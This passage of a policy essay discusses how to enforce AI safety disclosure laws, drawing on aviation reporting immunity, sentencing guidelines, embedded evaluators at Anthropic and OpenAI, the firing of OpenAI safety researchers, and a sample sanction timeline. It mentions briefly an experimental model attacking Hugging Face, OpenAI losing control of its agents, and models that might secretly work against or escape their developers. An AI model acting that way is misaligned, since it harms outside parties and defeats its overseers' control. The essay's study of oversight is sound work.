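| $0.2 million | $2 million | $0.4 million | Yes |

The first row resembles SB 53, which sets the same $1 million maximum penalty for breaking a safety framework and for failing to report an incident. A legislator can encourage reporting by punishing concealment more, as in the second row, or by punishing reported violations less, as in the third. But leniency makes the violation itself cheaper. If the developer in the third row gained $500,000 by breaking the rule, it could confess, pay $200,000 and keep $300,000.

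### What aviation forgives

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

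The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received well over a million. NASA's staff remove the names before sharing what they learn.

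The FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46F sets out what a reporter gets in return. The FAA does not use the report as evidence against the person who sent it. It may still learn of the violation in another way, for example from radar, and may still put a finding on the pilot's record. But it will not impose a fine or a suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
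3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
4. The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

The programme does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities. Its immunity gives pilots a legal reason to report their mistakes only because the FAA does suspend licences.

An AI developer is more like an airline than a pilot, and the FAA has a separate programme for companies. An airline can avoid a fine if it reports an inadvertent violation before the FAA hears of it, stops the violation immediately, and agrees on a lasting fix. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used this programme to report that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It then flew those aircraft on 1,451 more flights. The FAA supervisor who was supposed to check that it had stopped was too friendly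 with the airline and let it continue. Two FAA inspectors told Congress, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.

Anthropic would probably have met most of these conditions, since it found the intrusions itself and apparently had not intended them. But other companies had already suffered damage, so an AI programme that copied the exclusion for accidents might not have covered Anthropic. Such a programme also could not rely on anonymity. Thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, but there are only five or six leading AI developers, so readers could easily work out which one had filed an incident report.

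### Making the cover-up cost more

American criminal law already prices reporting and concealment separately. Under the US Sentencing Guidelines, a judge who fines a company for a crime starts from a base fine and multiplies it according to a culpability score. The score begins at five. A company that promptly reports its own offence, cooperates fully and accepts responsibility loses five points, while one that obstructs the investigation gains three. For a base fine of $10 million, with no other adjustments, the ranges are:

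| The company's conduct | Score | Recommended fine |
|---|---|---|
| Reports promptly, cooperates and accepts responsibility | 0 | $0.5–2 million |
| Does none of these things | 5 | $10–20 million |
| Obstructs the investigation | 8 | $16–32 million |

At the bottom of each range, the penalty after obstruction is 32 times the penalty after reporting, so reporting lowers the expected penalty even if concealment has only about a 3% chance of failing. But the guidelines apply only after a criminal conviction, while the new AI transparency laws rely on civil penalties.

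Individuals can be easier to deter than companies. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 and had them sign agreements to keep quiet, while the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach. New managers disclosed the theft a year later. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime. He was not charged over the weak security that let the hackers in.

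Even a large penalty for concealment is a weak deterrent when discovery is very unlikely. If outsiders have a 1% chance of learning about an incident, the penalty for concealing it must be more than a hundred times what reporting it would cost the company. Raising that chance requires people who can see what happens inside the company.

### Evaluators with a desk but no gavel

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing just before release could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

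Anthropic went first, announcing "employee-like access" on October 15 for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic"). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything itself because some of the information could help malicious actors or competitors.

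OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors, whom it names in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research studies whether models could secretly work against their developer. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reviews OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR looks for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models, works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

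Three of the arrangements compare as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training records and employees | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company may redact | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
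| Further limits on publication | None announced | Employees' statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Power to impose a sanction | None | None | None |

On November 5 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. METR had secured the right to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it listed the kinds it could not discuss. In METR's earlier pilot with four developers, however, redactions had generally hidden nothing important to its conclusions, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

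The limit on what Transluce may publish about internal models leaves a larger gap. Transluce will examine at least one such model but may publish results only on models that OpenAI has released, so the public would learn nothing from it about an experimental model of the kind that attacked Hugging Face. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses this limit and says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish which access requests the company refused.

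OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objecting that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which makes it awkward for employees to share bad news about the company. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

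Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has, and quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The comparison fails on power, because a bank examiner works for an agency that can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its managers, while METR can only publish, complain or leave.

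Publishing still has some effect. METR's November report prompted calls for new regulation, according to NPR. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can stop a release, but it belongs to the organisation under examination.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details.

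The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that he lost his job over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. According to the researchers' joint letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three researchers feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

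Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing what the three shared and which policies covered it. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator something it needs. But OpenAI's remaining staff have to guess what they may share, and cautious ones will share much less than the rules allow.

SB 53 may not help in such a case, because its whistleblower protection does not cover an employee who tells an outside evaluator. A legislature could extend the protection to employees who tell an evaluator the developer has given access. That would make it harder for the developer to dismiss someone who really had mishandled its secrets, so the protection should cover only information the evaluator needs for its agreed work.

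Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That became slightly less true in November, when California's suit made public what OpenAI had admitted to the state, under subpoena, about losing control of its agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democrats in Congress wrote to Altman in October asking him to protect whistleblowers. Their letter had no such legal force.

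### What a usable sanction needs

Evaluators and employees can expose a violation but not punish it, so somebody else has to be ready to respond. New York's hiring law, Britain's slavery statements and the American trial registry all failed partly because officials did not have to explain why they had not acted. A law can name one body and give it a deadline for deciding each credible complaint. European data protection law comes close, since a complainant can go to court if the authority ignores the complaint or does not report on its progress within three months. With a deadline, a busy agency may reject difficult cases just to clear them. Requiring written reasons makes that harder, but also takes staff time.

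Triggers fixed in advance go further by deciding some cases before they arise. Under a 1991 American law, a bank whose capital falls below set levels must stop paying dividends, limit its growth and, at the lowest level, normally face closure within 90 days. Officials need less courage to act because the law already specifies the response. But the trigger has to measure the right thing. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2011 that the rule had not prevented heavy losses in the financial crisis, partly because a bank's capital often falls only after its problems are serious. Similarly, an AI trigger tied to missing documents would detect late reports more reliably than dangerous models.

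Enforcement should also start small. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite describe it as a pyramid. Regulators spend most of their time at the base, persuading companies to comply. If persuasion fails, they move up to warnings, then civil penalties, then criminal penalties, and finally suspending or revoking a licence. When the company cooperates, they return to milder measures. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that persuasion works because the severe sanctions exist, so a regulator that has them seldom needs to use them.

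Escalating sanctions step by step helps balance punishment and disclosure, because a company that admits a mistake can expect a mild sanction. It also avoids the all-or-nothing choice that browser makers faced before they learned to withdraw trust in phases. But escalation takes time, and *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) points out that it may be unsuitable when the risk is catastrophic. A regulator that learns of an escaped model, for example, can't start with the mildest response.

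The agency needs the power to restrict a model, as well as fine its developer, among its most severe sanctions. A fixed fine matters less to a company as it grows, but losing the right to launch a product does not. The power should cover models that a developer uses only internally. Restrictions mostly hurt customers, and officials can abuse them, as critics of the June 2026 order against Anthropic feared. Published criteria for imposing restrictions would limit the abuse.

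Private suits can enforce the rules when the agency doesn't act. The US Clean Water Act lets citizens sue a polluter after giving it and the government 60 days' notice, unless the government is already prosecuting the case diligently. Any penalty goes to the Treasury, but the court can award the citizens their legal costs. A similar law for AI would let a group like the Midas Project sue when a company fails to publish a required document.

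California's Unfair Competition Law once let almost anyone sue, and some lawyers used it to extract settlements from small businesses over trivial breaches. In 2004 voters limited private suits to people who had lost money or property, so the four nonprofits now face a difficult argument about their standing. The limit is especially severe for a disclosure law. Shen and colleagues explain that a copyright owner suing under AB 2013 would have to show a loss caused by the developer's silence about its data, rather than by the use of the data.

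Competitors could also sue. Shen and colleagues mention POM Wonderful, a juice company that sued Coca-Cola over the labelling of a pomegranate drink under a federal law on false advertising. A developer that had paid for careful testing might likewise sue a rival that falsely advertised the same care. But companies that sue over false claims tend to invite questions about their own. POM's health claims were under federal investigation at the time, and a jury eventually found for Coca-Cola.

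All of this requires staff who understand the models. AI companies can pay such people far more than a government does, so an agency will lose some of them and may hesitate to offend companies that could later hire the rest. Charging developers for the cost of supervision, as New York will, protects the agency's budget but gives the industry a fee to bargain over.

Finally, the company needs to be able to appeal to someone independent of the agency. Browser makers do not have to offer certificate authorities an appeal, which the authorities have reason to resent. An appeal guards against mistakes and makes officials explain their evidence, but it also lets a rich company delay the sanction. Courts can reduce the delay by hearing urgent cases within weeks and keeping a limited restriction in place until they rule, though a developer that wins will have lost sales unnecessarily.

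### Current proposals

The most prominent plan comes from a company it would regulate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

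The power to block training goes well beyond SB 53's fines and would apply before a model reaches any customer. The waiting period is a trigger like those in banking law, although officials would still have to judge when one model is "much stronger" than another. The power would do little to deter violations if no official had a duty to consider using it.

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". The term normally describes an agency that serves the industry it supervises. Large companies can also capture the rules by asking for requirements that they already meet and smaller competitors cannot afford. Anthropic already has evaluators in its offices, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost its rivals.

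The charge is weaker against the rest of the plan. A government with the power to block training could also use it against Anthropic, and a rule limited to the leading developers does not burden start-ups. Anthropic's motives also matter less than who fills in the details, since a vague law would let companies write thin frameworks again. Ayres and Braithwaite's proposed remedy for capture also fits here: give public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat at its negotiations with companies, and a right to sue.

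Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of AI governance, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed markets for regulation. The government would define the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and license competing private bodies to find ways to achieve them. Gallagher sees this as a possible answer to the problem of companies writing their own standards. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create a similar system, in which licensed Independent Verification Organizations would judge whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds.

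Freedman and Hadfield argue for the bill partly because it would build up expertise outside the companies and give insurers something to rely on. Freedman leads Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea. Private bodies can pay better salaries than a government agency and change their tests faster than a legislature can. But developers would presumably prefer the most lenient body, as banks did with credit rating agencies before 2008, so the scheme depends on the government being willing to cancel a licence. Freedman and Hadfield explain who would verify a framework but not what would happen to a developer that failed.

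Independent audits leave the same question open. Illinois will require them from 2028, and Gallagher reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute has begun developing the methods auditors would need.

Shen and colleagues make a more modest proposal than any of these plans. They want legislation to assign enforcement to one primary agency, give it adequate resources, and make penalties proportional to the scope and scale of the violation. They find that AB 2013 meets none of these requirements. It names no agency, California has little AI expertise to enforce it, and the penalty would probably be the small one in the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 does better on assigning enforcement to one agency, but its fixed maximum penalty does not meet the proportionality requirement.

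The American trial registry suggests that these principles are not enough, because the FDA had the authority to impose fines but for years imposed none. The list would also need to include a duty to decide.

### One missing assessment, followed up the ladder

Take an invented developer with $20 billion in annual revenue. Its framework promises to assess whether each new model could escape human control, but the report on its latest model has no such assessment. Releasing the model early raises its revenue by 1%, or about $550,000 a day. Under the elements described above, a law could work like this:

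| Days after release | What the agency does | What ends the matter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Publishes a notice that the assessment is missing | The developer shows where it appears, or publishes it |
| 10 | Starts a daily charge of 2% of revenue, backdated to the release | The developer completes and publishes the assessment |
| 30 | Decides in writing whether the developer broke its framework, after demanding any records it needs | The agency finds no breach |
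| 31 | Bars new customers from the model and blocks the developer's next release | An outside evaluator confirms that the assessment is adequate |
| 90 | Ends all sales of the model, on a date announced at day 31 | The same confirmation |

In this illustrative example, the charge of about $1.1 million a day is twice the developer's daily gain, so it deters the developer if the chance of having to pay exceeds 50%. By day 30, the developer owes $33 million and has gained about $16 million.

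How far the sanctions escalate depends on what the developer did. If it ran the assessment but forgot to publish it, it can publish on day 4 and pay nothing. It can also argue, as OpenAI has, that the substance appears under another heading, and the agency must respond by day 30. If the developer skipped the assessment but says so before the notice, the law could halve the charge and delay the ban on new customers while the developer completes the assessment. The law should not cancel the charge, because skipping the assessment was a choice, and aviation's immunity also excludes deliberate violations.

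A developer that falsely claims to have run the assessment should face the ban immediately, plus a separate penalty for the lie. If outsiders have a one-in-five chance of discovering the lie, the combined sanctions must exceed five times what an honest developer would lose. An embedded evaluator or a protected employee raises that chance, so a smaller penalty can deter lying equally well.

On day 31 the developer may appeal, and a judge hears the case within a few weeks. In the meantime, the charge keeps growing but nobody collects it, existing customers keep the model, and new customers wait. If the agency misses its own deadline on day 30, a campaign group can take the case to court instead.

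The only exception to the timetable is when the late assessment shows that the model can escape its developer's control. The agency should then suspend all use of the model the same day, including inside the company, and hear objections afterwards.
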